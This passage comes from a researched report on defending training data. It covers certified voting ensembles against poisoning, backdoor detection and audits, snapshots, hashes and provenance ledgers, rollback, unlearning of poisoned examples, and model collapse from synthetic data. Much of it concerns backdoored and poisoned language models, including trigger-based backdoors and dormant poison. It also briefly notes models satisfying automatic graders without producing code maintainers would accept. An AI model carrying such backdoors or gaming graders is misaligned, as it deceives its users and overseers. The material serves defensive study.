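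Tolerating 250 poisoned examples requires a lead of more than 500 votes, so more than 500 parts are needed even if every model agrees. If the votes split in the ratio 35 to 15, more than 1,250 parts are needed. With 501 parts, each model's data term is about 6.5 times as large as with all the data. The hospital would have about 200 records per model, and a developer with 15 trillion tokens would have 30 billion tokens per model. Total training compute does not have to rise, because each example still trains only one model of the original size. But the developer would have to run 501 models to answer each question.

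The method can break down when a dataset has few labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to models that learn from networks of linked items, only a few of which are labelled. When the data was split into 100 parts, accuracy fell to just over 20%. Further training on labels predicted by the models themselves or by other models generally restored it to 70% to 80%. But if an attacker could change both labels and links, the data could be split into only about ten parts, and there was almost no usable guarantee against even one change.

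### When only the labels are in doubt

An attacker may be able to change labels, such as patients' recorded outcomes, but not the examples, such as their scans. Each model can then learn general features from all the examples without their labels, and only the labels have to stay in separate parts. With 1,000 parts, this version of Levine and Feizi's vote was 89% accurate on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed training labels for at least half the test images.

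The standard guarantee also assumes that one false label is enough to change a model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change in each part to change its model's vote. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this calculation tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 parts with the standard guarantee.

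This result is promising for developers with little data because each of the ten models can use a tenth of the labels instead of a thousandth. However, the exact calculation applies to an idealised network of infinite width, and the guarantee covers only changed labels, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who can fabricate entire patient records.

### Voting on text

Votes between diagnoses are easy to count, but a language model chooses each token of an answer from tens of thousands. If poisoned data changes the third token, the models choose the fourth in a different context, so the votes they cast after the original third token no longer apply. Voting on whole answers avoids this problem, but models can word the same idea differently, which splits the vote.

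Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, partly solve this by having the models vote on one token at a time. They calculate how many poisoned examples each vote can tolerate and apply the smallest of these numbers to the whole passage. With fewer poisoned examples than that, the first token can't change, so the models choose the second in the same context, and the same reasoning applies to each later token.

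The team divided a dataset of people's preferences between pairs of answers into 20 parts and fine-tuned three language models on each part. Ordinary voting guaranteed only short passages, averaging about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example and half a token or less against nine.

Ghitu and Wicker got much better results by guaranteeing less. They proved that poison can't produce a particular harmful output, rather than that it can't change the answer at all. They tested this on models that choose which software tool to use for a request. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100, fine-tuned a model on each part, and had the models vote. For half the test requests, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples to make the vote choose a different tool. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model without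 fine-tuning. Running the 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3, though running them in parallel would remove most of the delay.

A hundred examples were enough for each part because the original model had already learned language from a much larger dataset. But all 500 voting models started from that original model, so any backdoor in it would be in all of them. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Extending it to the original training data would require training hundreds of language models from scratch on separate text.

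Voting can also help where it can't guarantee protection. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with an existing attack, the attack's highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%. In the same test, it succeeded 5.7% of the time against a vote of 20 models. An attacker who expected a vote might succeed more often.

### Testing the finished model

Developers can also look for signs of poisoning after training. They can't feasibly try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 33 trillion three-token sequences, which would take about 1,000 years to test at 1,000 a second. Detection methods instead look for traces of the backdoor in how the model works. These methods usually need access to the model's parameters and a small set of clean examples, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao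 and colleagues, 2026). The developer has both, but someone who uses the model through a website doesn't. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) considers a user who has downloaded a model but has no clean version to compare it with and knows neither the trigger nor the intended behaviour.

Other detectors check inputs while the model is in use. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets the threshold for one detector using only 50 clean prompts. On models without a backdoor, the detector wrongly flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of clean prompts. At those rates, a service that receives a million prompts a day would get at least 52,000 false alarms, far too many for people to review. A hospital that makes 100 predictions a day would get five to eight, which a doctor could check.

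Auditing a model means questioning it directly, often using another language model. Draganov and colleagues recommend audits in addition to filtering. Their audits sometimes detected that an attack had taken place, but did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

Shifted beliefs are easier to test for, because the defender can choose the subjects that matter most. Suppose the hospital sets aside 1,000 trustworthy records, including 100 from patients with the implant whose recorded failure rate the attacker cut from 20% to 10%. A model trained on the false outcomes would predict about 10 failures among those 100 patients, but about 20 would have occurred. That is more than three standard deviations above the prediction, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Keeping 1,000 of its 100,000 records out of training would raise the hospital's data term by only 0.3%. The test works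 only if the attacker couldn't alter those records too, so they should come from a separate source, such as a national implant registry.

### Choosing a defence

Strict filtering suits developers with abundant data, who can discard thousands of sound documents for each poisoned one. They also have enough data to divide among hundreds of models, but running all of them for every answer would usually cost too much. Differential privacy at VaultGemma's level lowers model quality too much to be worth using against poisoning alone. For most large developers, the practical choice is to filter the data and test the finished model, though neither guarantees protection.

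Developers with scarce data should check flagged examples by hand before discarding any. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is feasible for them if they fine-tune an existing model they trust, because each part then needs few examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor, whatever the defence. Voting with the most data-efficient learner would then be close to the best possible method, and halving the number of examples a learner needs would roughly double the number of poisoned examples it could withstand.

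With 100 records per part, the hospital could train 1,000 models and tolerate at most 499 false outcomes, and only when all the models agreed. The hypothetical attacker changed 1,000 outcomes. To guarantee a prediction against that many, the hospital would need more than 2,000 parts, each with fewer than 50 records and only about five from patients with the implant. Comparing predictions with trustworthy outcomes would protect the hospital from tampering on that scale better than voting would.

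## How can datasets be protected, and how are data and models restored after damage?

Filtering, voting and added noise all lose some data or some of the information in it. Keeping good copies mostly requires storage, which costs far less than collecting new text or data from new patients. But a copy that protects a dataset against loss may do nothing against poisoning.

### Live copies and snapshots

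A live copy repeats every change to the original within seconds. If a disk fails, the hospital can keep working from the live copy. But if someone falsifies a patient's outcome, the live copy soon contains the same false outcome. If a faulty program deletes old files, as happened at Kyoto University, they disappear from the live copy too.

A snapshot is a dated copy that nobody can alter. One made before an attack still holds the true outcomes whatever happens to the live database, so snapshots guard against both poisoning and loss. However, a snapshot lacks any records added after it was made. The invented hospital completes about 55 records a day, so with weekly snapshots it could lose almost 400. A live copy includes those recent records, so it is worth having both.

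Adding copies helps only if they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose the hospital keeps three copies, each with a 1% chance of destruction in a given year, and replaces lost ones only at the end of the year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the whole 1% comes from a single cause that would destroy all three, such as a fire in the only building, the chance is still 1%, the same as with one copy.

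Most real cases fall in between. If a tenth of each copy's risk comes from a shared cause, the chance of losing everything is about 0.1%, a thousand times what it would be if the copies failed independently. A fourth copy in the same building would hardly lower that chance, but moving one copy to another city would. Like a fire, a program that can write to every copy can destroy them all, and so can anyone who steals the password of an administrator with access to every copy.

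Snapshots also have to be kept for longer than an attack can stay hidden. If a hospital deletes its snapshots after 90 days and discovers tampering a year after it began, all the remaining snapshots are poisoned. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection takes months to years, which suggests keeping at least a few snapshots for several years. This is affordable. The 60 terabytes of text used to train Llama 3 8B would cost about $14,400 a year to store at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, and later snapshots can save space by recording only what has changed.

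The law can be a bigger obstacle to keeping unalterable copies than the price, because such copies conflict with a patient's right to have records erased. One way around this is to encrypt each patient's records with a separate key, so that destroying the key makes those records unreadable in every snapshot at once.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance

A cryptographic hash lets the owner of a snapshot check that nobody has changed it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single character gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. The owner records the hash when making the snapshot, recomputes it later and compares the two.

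Comparing a file with its recorded hash won't reveal tampering if an attacker can replace both. A digital signature makes that harder. The owner signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so the attacker would also have to steal the private key. Neither technique shows that the data are true. If a clerk enters a false outcome before the file is hashed, the file still gets a valid hash.

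Provenance, the record of where each item came from and what people did to it, helps protect a dataset. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five other agencies, recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. Anyone who revises the data signs the revision. Each entry can include the hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on.

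A good ledger can save a lot of data. In the earlier example, the hospital discarded a whole year of records because it could not tell which outcomes were false. If the ledger had shown that one account entered all the false outcomes, the hospital could have examined that account's entries and discarded only the false ones. The data term would then have risen by 0.3% instead of 7%. The ledger would have helped less if the attacker had used many people's accounts, or if patients had given false answers that honest staff wrote down.

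Access control limits who can change the data. The hospital could require a second person to approve any change to a recorded outcome, and could deny the administrators of the live database permission to delete snapshots. This uses staff time but no data. It is of little help to a developer who collects text from public websites, where strangers decide what each page contains.

Another check is to collect the same data independently. If the hospital and a national registry both record each patient's outcome, an attacker who can change only one of the two records creates a mismatch. With three sources, the hospital can take a majority vote. If each source is wrong about 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.03% of cases.

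Independent collection is cheap when the second source already exists. When the developer has to pay for it, that money can't be spent on new examples. On a fixed budget, recording every case twice halves the number of cases, which raises the data term by 23%. Recording every case three times raises it by 39%.

### What an integrity check costs in data

Hashes could also protect datasets made of links. Carlini and colleagues proposed them as a defence against the attack through lapsed domains. The maintainer publishes the SHA-256 hash of each image along with its address. The developer's download program hashes each file it receives and discards any whose hash doesn't match the published one.

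The check stops the attack completely, but it also rejects images that websites have changed in ordinary ways, such as by resizing, cropping or saving them in a different format. To measure this, Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M, a set of captioned web images, with a new download in 2023. The last column of the table uses the usual exponent of 0.3, which comes from text, so it is only a rough guide for images.

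| Images | Number | Share of original | Data term multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded in 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% | 1.00 |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% | 1.04 |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million | 33% | 1.39 |

The check therefore rejected 62% of the images that were still online. Carlini and colleagues did not count how many of the changes were harmless, but almost all probably were. They estimated that an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in the ten datasets they studied. A developer with billions of images may accept the loss, but for someone with a small collection of rare images, the check could do more damage than the attack it prevents.

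A perceptual hash would reject fewer legitimate images, because it changes little when an image is resized or compressed. But this also lets an attacker craft a poisoned image that still matches, so Carlini and colleagues do not consider it a meaningful defence. They also discuss trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but the developer would lose every pair that appears on only one.

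Storing the images themselves avoids the problem, if the law allows it. *Public Domain 12M* describes a dataset that does this, using only images marked as free of copyright. Users can report a problematic image, and the maintainers either restore it or replace it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. Each image has its own log of changes. The dataset is much smaller as a result, with 12.4 million images, whereas LAION-5B listed billions.

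Waiting can also help where volunteers review new material. To keep short-lived malicious edits out of Wikipedia's snapshots, Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimate that extending the review period on English Wikipedia from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. The makers of Public Domain 12M waited two weeks before downloading new images from two sites with active moderators. Such a delay loses almost no data, but it doesn't help with pages that nobody reviews or with changes that look correct to a human reader.

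### Finding the date and rolling back

*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that defenders often discover poison only after a model has learned from it. Recovery then begins with finding out when the contamination started. If the hospital suspects that someone altered existing records, it can compare the live database with older snapshots. This will reveal every altered outcome, and the hospital can restore the true values without losing any records. The comparison won't reveal records that were false when they were first entered.

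For those, the hospital can work backwards from the model's errors. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls it "poison forensics" to trace an attack seen in a deployed model back to the training examples responsible. *Delta-Influence* (2024) does this with the influence method described earlier. The hospital could also train a small test model on an old snapshot, see whether it makes the same error, and keep halving the range of dates when the poisoning could have begun. With 365 daily snapshots, nine test models would be enough.

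The date found this way may be later than the start of the poisoning, because a backdoor may have no visible effect until enough poison has built up. It is safer to return to a snapshot from well before that date.

Everything collected since that snapshot is now in doubt. When data arrives at a steady rate,

records in doubt = detection delay × flow

For the hospital, a delay of one year puts 20,000 records in doubt. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its launch, after Twitter users had taught it to post abuse, so less than a day of conversations was in doubt.

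The share of the dataset in doubt is the detection delay divided by the dataset's age, regardless of how fast data arrives. A one-year delay affects half of a two-year-old dataset, and discarding that half raises the data term by 23%. The same delay affects only 5% of a twenty-year-old dataset, and discarding that data raises the term by less than 2%. Slow detection therefore does the most damage to young datasets. The discarded data is also the newest, so it is worth more than its share of the records. Using the seven-year half-life from Reddit, the latest fifth of the hospital's records holds about 24% of the total value.

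When data arrives slowly, so does evidence of the errors, which makes the delay longer, but there are also few enough doubtful records for people to check. If the hospital knows that the poison concerns an implant that a tenth of its patients received, it only has to compare 2,000 records with the original charts. At 15 minutes each, this would take 500 hours and save a year of waiting. Checking all 20,000 would take one person almost three years. A developer training on web data can't check a trillion doubtful tokens by hand, but can more easily train without them.

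The hospital can keep later records from systems the attacker couldn't access and check the rest starting with the rarest cases, since common ones are the easiest to replace. It should then test the retrained model instead of assuming that deletion has helped. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant poison that stays inactive until someone deletes certain other examples.

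### The cost of retraining

The last step in recovery is to retrain the model on the cleaned data. This may take a few hours for a hospital that fine-tunes an existing model, but it can cost a large developer millions of dollars. Meta used about 1.3 million processor-hours to train Llama 3 8B, so repeating the run would cost roughly $2.6 million at an assumed $2 per processor-hour, and the largest models take far more computing.

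Saving a model's parameters at intervals lets a developer resume from a point before the model trained on poisoned data, but only if it trained on the data in the order of collection. Developers usually shuffle their data, which spreads the poisoned examples over the whole run.

Training separate models on separate parts of the data, as in the voting defence, can reduce the amount of retraining, because only the models that learned from poisoned examples need it. With 50 parts, ten poisoned examples would mean retraining at most ten models, or a fifth of the original training. But if an attacker scattered 250 poisoned examples at random, on average fewer than one of the 50 parts would be free of them.

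### Can a model unlearn poison?

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model without fully retraining it. Ideally, the result is the same as a model trained without those examples. Researchers first developed it mainly so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data, and later proposed using it to repair poisoned models.

In an early test, *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) flipped the labels of some of a small image classifier's training images and then applied an unlearning method. Accuracy recovered substantially, even when half of the labels had been false. However, a model can regain its accuracy and still keep a hidden behaviour, because accuracy measures only how well the model works in general.

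In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) poisoned the data used to train an image classifier and to fine-tune a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on film reviews. They applied eight unlearning methods, giving each one the exact set of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. No method removed every kind of poison, and none matched retraining without the poisoned data.

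The simplest method, which is to keep training the model on the remaining clean data, did well against poison meant to lower overall accuracy. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Poisoned images | Before repair | After continued training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.7% | 87.7% | 89.2% |
| 1,000 | 77.2% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| 1,250 | 69.6% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

Continued training recovered between 80% and 87% of the lost accuracy. It usually failed against poison designed to make the model misclassify particular images, although general accuracy stayed high. Reversing the training steps for the poisoned examples helped against this targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. However, it left the classifier guessing at random in the experiment shown in the table.

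Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a more sensitive test of whether a model has forgotten something. They added faint random noise ξ, with standard deviation σ, to some of the training images. The noise barely affects accuracy but leaves a trace in the parameters, which they measured for each image with

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's pixels, and ⟨g, ξ⟩ measures how closely g aligns with the noise ξ. For a model that has never seen the noise, I averages zero. Training on the noisy images raises the average, and perfect unlearning would bring it back to zero. Most of the methods had looked successful on a standard privacy test that checks for unusually low loss. The noise test showed that none of them had fully removed the examples.

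The team offers two explanations and supports them with experiments on simpler models. Poison moves the parameters further than the same number of clean examples, so a small compute budget may not be enough to move them back. It also moves them in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so more training on clean data does little to reverse the change. This fits how slowly clean training weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor. Fine-tuning on examples of the right behaviour worked better on that backdoor and takes few resources, but it requires knowing what to correct.

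*MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, again assuming that the model's owner had found all the poison. It concluded that their effectiveness varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack. The method from *Learn to Unlearn* could not maintain accuracy when the number of flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that attackers can also use poisoned data to make some forms of unlearning much slower.

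### When only some of the poison is known

All these tests gave the developer a complete list of the poisoned examples, which a real developer would rarely have. In 2024 Goel and colleagues introduced the term "corrective unlearning" for the harder problem of repairing a model when only some of the bad data is known. Retraining is no longer a reliable standard then, because the new model learns the same backdoor from the poison that nobody found.

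Removing the poisoned documents a developer has found and retraining may or may not remove a backdoor, depending on how many poisoned documents remain. In Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, so a developer who found 150 of the 250 and retrained without them would probably have removed it. If the attacker had planted 2,500, the developer would have had to find 2,400 to leave only 100.

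Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, looked for a method that needs only a sample of the poison. They built on selective synaptic dampening, which edits the parameters directly. The method estimates how important each parameter θ is to the known poison (I_p) and to the training data as a whole (I_all). If I_p is more than α times I_all, it replaces θ with

θ × min(λ × I_all/I_p, 1)

where α sets how many parameters it changes and λ how strongly it shrinks them. Examples with the same trigger probably rely on many of the same parameters, so a few known ones can reveal where the backdoor is. The new version estimates importance in a way that produces fewer extreme values and so damages fewer useful parameters.

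The team tested it on two image classifiers with 0.2% to 2% of the data poisoned. Across the tests, the developer had found anywhere from one poisoned example to all of them. The table shows averages over these cases. An image counts as healed if the model classifies it correctly despite the trigger.

| Repair | Triggered images healed | Loss of general accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7% | not given |
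| Selective synaptic dampening | 83.4% | 5.7% |
| New version | 93.7% | 1.4% |

Selective synaptic dampening was also one of the eight methods that failed in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests. The type of poison probably explains much of the difference. The main tests in *Potion* used the same small patch of white pixels in every poisoned image, while Pawelczyk and colleagues' targeted attack made different faint changes to each image. The method therefore looks promising for simple backdoors, but these results are little evidence of how well it would work on a large language model with a trigger of unknown form. For a developer with a sound snapshot from before the attack, retraining is still the safer choice.

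### Official guidance and how far developers follow it

The NSA, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. Its ten recommended practices include tracking provenance, checking hashes, signing revisions, restricting access, encrypting data and reviewing risks regularly. The agencies also advise organisations to verify outside datasets before using them, and to consider asking suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. Such a certificate has limited value because poisoned data can go unnoticed for months.

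None of the ten practices covers backup copies, though the document refers readers to a general catalogue of security controls that does. It also advises against storing suspicious data. That is sensible for a working dataset, but a developer who destroys the suspect examples can no longer study them or use them to repair a model. Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that complete unlearning requires the poisoned examples. Storing them in a separate, locked location would keep them out of the working dataset but available for study and repair. A developer with scarce data could also reinstate any that turn out to be sound.

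NIST's March 2025 taxonomy of attacks is more cautious about defences. It says developers can usually detect attacks on overall accuracy with ordinary performance tests, but targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. It suggests limiting targeted poisoning with access controls, data cleaning and provenance records, and with differential privacy where the loss of accuracy is acceptable. It lists retraining, fine-tuning and pruning (removing parts of the network) as options for a model with a known backdoor, but warns that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers with fixed triggers.

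Both documents are voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says organisations are "encouraged" to review the joint advice, and NIST describes its taxonomy as "voluntary guidance". Companies seldom publish details of how they protect their training data, so it is hard to tell how many organisations comply.

The clearest evidence of adoption is older and concerns only hashes. Carlini and colleagues examined ten image datasets and found that only two came with hashes. Six more added them after the team contacted the maintainers. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, which made 75% of the download requests they observed. But publishing hashes does not ensure that developers use them. For each of the two datasets that already had hashes, only one of the six most popular download scripts included a check, and for one of the datasets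 users had to run it separately.

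## Can synthetic data or more efficient learning remove the limit?

Backups preserve the data a developer already has, but they don't make new data arrive faster. A developer who can't wait could use synthetic data, which a model or simulation generates. The developer could also train a model to learn more from each example, as Kim and colleagues did with strong weight decay and averaged models. Researchers disagree about how far either approach can go.

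### When generated data add information

Suppose the invented hospital trains a model on its 100,000 records and uses it to generate a million more. The new records can contain only what the model had already learned, plus its mistakes. If the model overestimates how often an implant works, the generated records will too, and training another model on them won't correct the error.

Generated data can add information if something outside the model checks it. For example, a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Suppose a model finds a correct proof on 10% of its attempts at a hard problem. In 30 independent attempts, it has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of finding at least one, and the checker will identify it. A model trained on the accepted proofs learns only from correct examples, even though 90% of the attempts were wrong.

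Google DeepMind used this method to train AlphaProof, which it described in *Nature* in 2025. Another model translated about a million maths problems into tens of millions of formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from the proofs that the checker accepted. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. However, some problems took it up to three days, while the contestants had nine hours in total.

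The rules of a game can also supply the outside signal. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Every result was reliable because the program's simulator followed the rules of chess exactly.

Most checks are less reliable. Suppose a test accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right on 10% of its attempts, 69% of the accepted answers will be correct. If it is right on only 1%, 17% will be. A test that works well on moderately hard problems could therefore add mostly wrong answers to the training data when the problems are very hard.

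Automatic checks of software don't always match the judgment of the people who maintain it. The benchmark SWE-bench tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites a finding that the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A model trained to satisfy those graders could therefore improve its score without writing more code that the maintainers would use.

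Simulated people can be misleading too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 language models that simulated users, on the same 165 tasks with the same AI agent. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong, which could change how often the agent succeeded. They also often rated the agent more favourably than people did. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap between their behaviour and that of real users. These studies concern testing, but an agent trained with the same simulators would get little practice with difficult users.

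### Rewriting scarce text

Unchecked synthetic text can also help. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) mixed web pages with up to 32 rewritten versions of each page. The rewrites lowered the loss on ordinary web text about as much as having 1.48 times the real data. Combining the versions of each page into one long document raised the figure to 1.80. With β = 0.3, a factor of 1.80 would cut the data term by about 16%.

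Some of this benefit could come from knowledge that the rewriting model gained from its own training data. But *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes an experiment in which the rewriting model had learned only from the text it was rewriting, and a model with 3 billion parameters still benefited. So rewriting seems to help partly because a model learns more from a fact that appears in several forms.

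If the hospital could get the same 1.80-fold gain, its 100,000 records would be as useful as 180,000, which would save four years of collection. But nobody has shown that the method works on patient records. Rewriting a doctor's notes might help a model understand them, but it wouldn't reveal the outcome of an operation the hospital had not yet performed.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports results from more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were worse. The ordinary text was unfiltered, so rewriting may have helped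 partly by cleaning it up.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws* cites a study in which the gains from synthetic maths text levelled off at around 300 billion tokens. The paper adds that three recent scaling laws for synthetic data leave out the compute needed to generate the text. Their recommended mixtures therefore apply only if that compute is negligible, which it isn't when a developer makes 32 versions of every page.

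### How model collapse works

Model collapse is the degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models. The simplest example uses a normal distribution. Draw 100 samples from it, estimate the mean and variance, draw 100 new samples from the estimated distribution, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

s² = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the n samples. Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so this estimate is too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n on average. After 100 generations of 100 samples, the average variance left is

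0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or 37% of the original. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the average at 100%. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance in each run still shrinks toward zero. This is possible because the changes multiply. A variance that falls by 20% and then rises by 20% ends up 4% lower, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average up.

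| Estimate of the variance | Average left after 100 generations | Median left after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by n | 37% | 13% |
| Divide by n − 1 | 100% | 36% |

The process is slow when each generation has many samples. With a million instead of 100, it would take about a million generations to lose as much. Rare cases disappear much sooner. According to Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that appears 100 times in the original text is almost certain to survive ten generations, but one that appears once has a 16% chance. If the hospital replaced its records with generated ones ten times in a row, it would have an 18% chance of losing every example of the anaesthetic reaction that ten of its patients had.

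### Replacing real data or adding to them

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which replaced the real data with synthetic data. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and continued for several generations. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. However, those runs used ten epochs instead of five, so the real text may not explain the whole difference.

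Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers are more likely to add generated data to their existing data than to replace it. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories. When the stories generated by each model replaced the previous dataset, the models' loss rose. When the generated stories were added to the originals, the loss stayed level or fell. Dataset size didn't fully explain the difference, because the loss still rose when they generated equally large datasets without keeping the originals.

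They also proved a limit on the damage in a simplified regression model. If each generation replaces the data, the squared error after k generations is k times the error after the first. If the data accumulate, generation i makes up only 1/i of the pool and contributes at most 1/i² as much error as the first. The total can't exceed

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's error. The table includes an intermediate case, in which the developer discards all earlier data but generates a larger dataset each time.

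| Generations | Replace the data | Replace with growing datasets | Accumulate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories used as real data in the experiments, so even the first generation of models learned from synthetic text. In a test on pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly as data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

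Part of the later dispute is about definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. One team called this collapse because the error had increased, while another disagreed because the error had a limit. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2024 accumulation study, conclude that developers can easily avoid the most feared scenarios but the loss of rare cases is a real threat. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites opposing work, including a claim that accumulating data only delays collapse.

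More recent results suggest that the type of synthetic data matters. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rewritten web text, but mixtures containing synthetic textbooks did show the patterns that the theory predicts. Their experiments covered only one generation. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that text generated from a limited set of human documents helped models and was no less varied than the originals. Both results suggest keeping synthetic text close to real sources. They are consistent with the conclusion of *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) that collapse is inevitable with purely synthetic data, but that a large enough share of real data keeps training stable.

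### When nobody can tell which data are real

A developer who collects web pages often doesn't know who or what wrote them. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study this situation using a normal distribution. In each round t, a batch of b_t samples joins a growing pool. A fraction α_t of the batch comes from the latest fitted model and the rest from the real distribution, but the estimator treats them all alike. It converges to the truth if and only if

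Σ (1 − α_t) × b_t/N_(t+1) = ∞

where N_(t+1) is the size of the pool after the batch joins it. Each term is the share of the pool made up of newly added real data. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is infinite, so even that is enough eventually. The real share can also fall toward zero, as long as it does so slowly.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. If less than half of each batch is generated, the error in the mean falls at the same rate as with purely real data, apart from a constant factor. Above half, with equal batches, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to

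t^(−2(1 − α))

At 90% generated, halving the squared error takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many when all the data are real.

Generated data can also increase the error by a constant factor. In the same model, if a quarter of each batch is generated, the squared error eventually settles at twice its value with all-real data. Removing the generated quarter would reduce it to 1.33 times that value, so in this case the smaller dataset is better.

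The public web is near that level. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. At the current rate, it would reach half around the end of 2029. The theory does not imply that language models will suddenly get worse at that point, because many of those pages also contain human writing and language is far more complicated than a normal distribution.

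### The value of older archives

Text from before 2023 has become useful because little of it is AI-generated. The estimated share of pages with AI text grew by only 0.2 percentage points a year from January 2019 to February 2023. Developers can keep this older text in the training mixture to preserve rare words and subjects, and can use it to measure how often an AI detector wrongly flags human writing. A hash of an archive of this text, published in 2022, would let developers verify that nobody had added generated text since.

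Such archives still go out of date. If general web text loses half its value in seven years, as Reddit text did, an archive from 2020 would be about as useful in 2034 as new text a quarter of its size. A developer would also need new human text, preferably with a record of its origin. Shumailov and colleagues expected data from real interactions between people and language models to become more valuable for this reason.

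### Reed's case for slow progress

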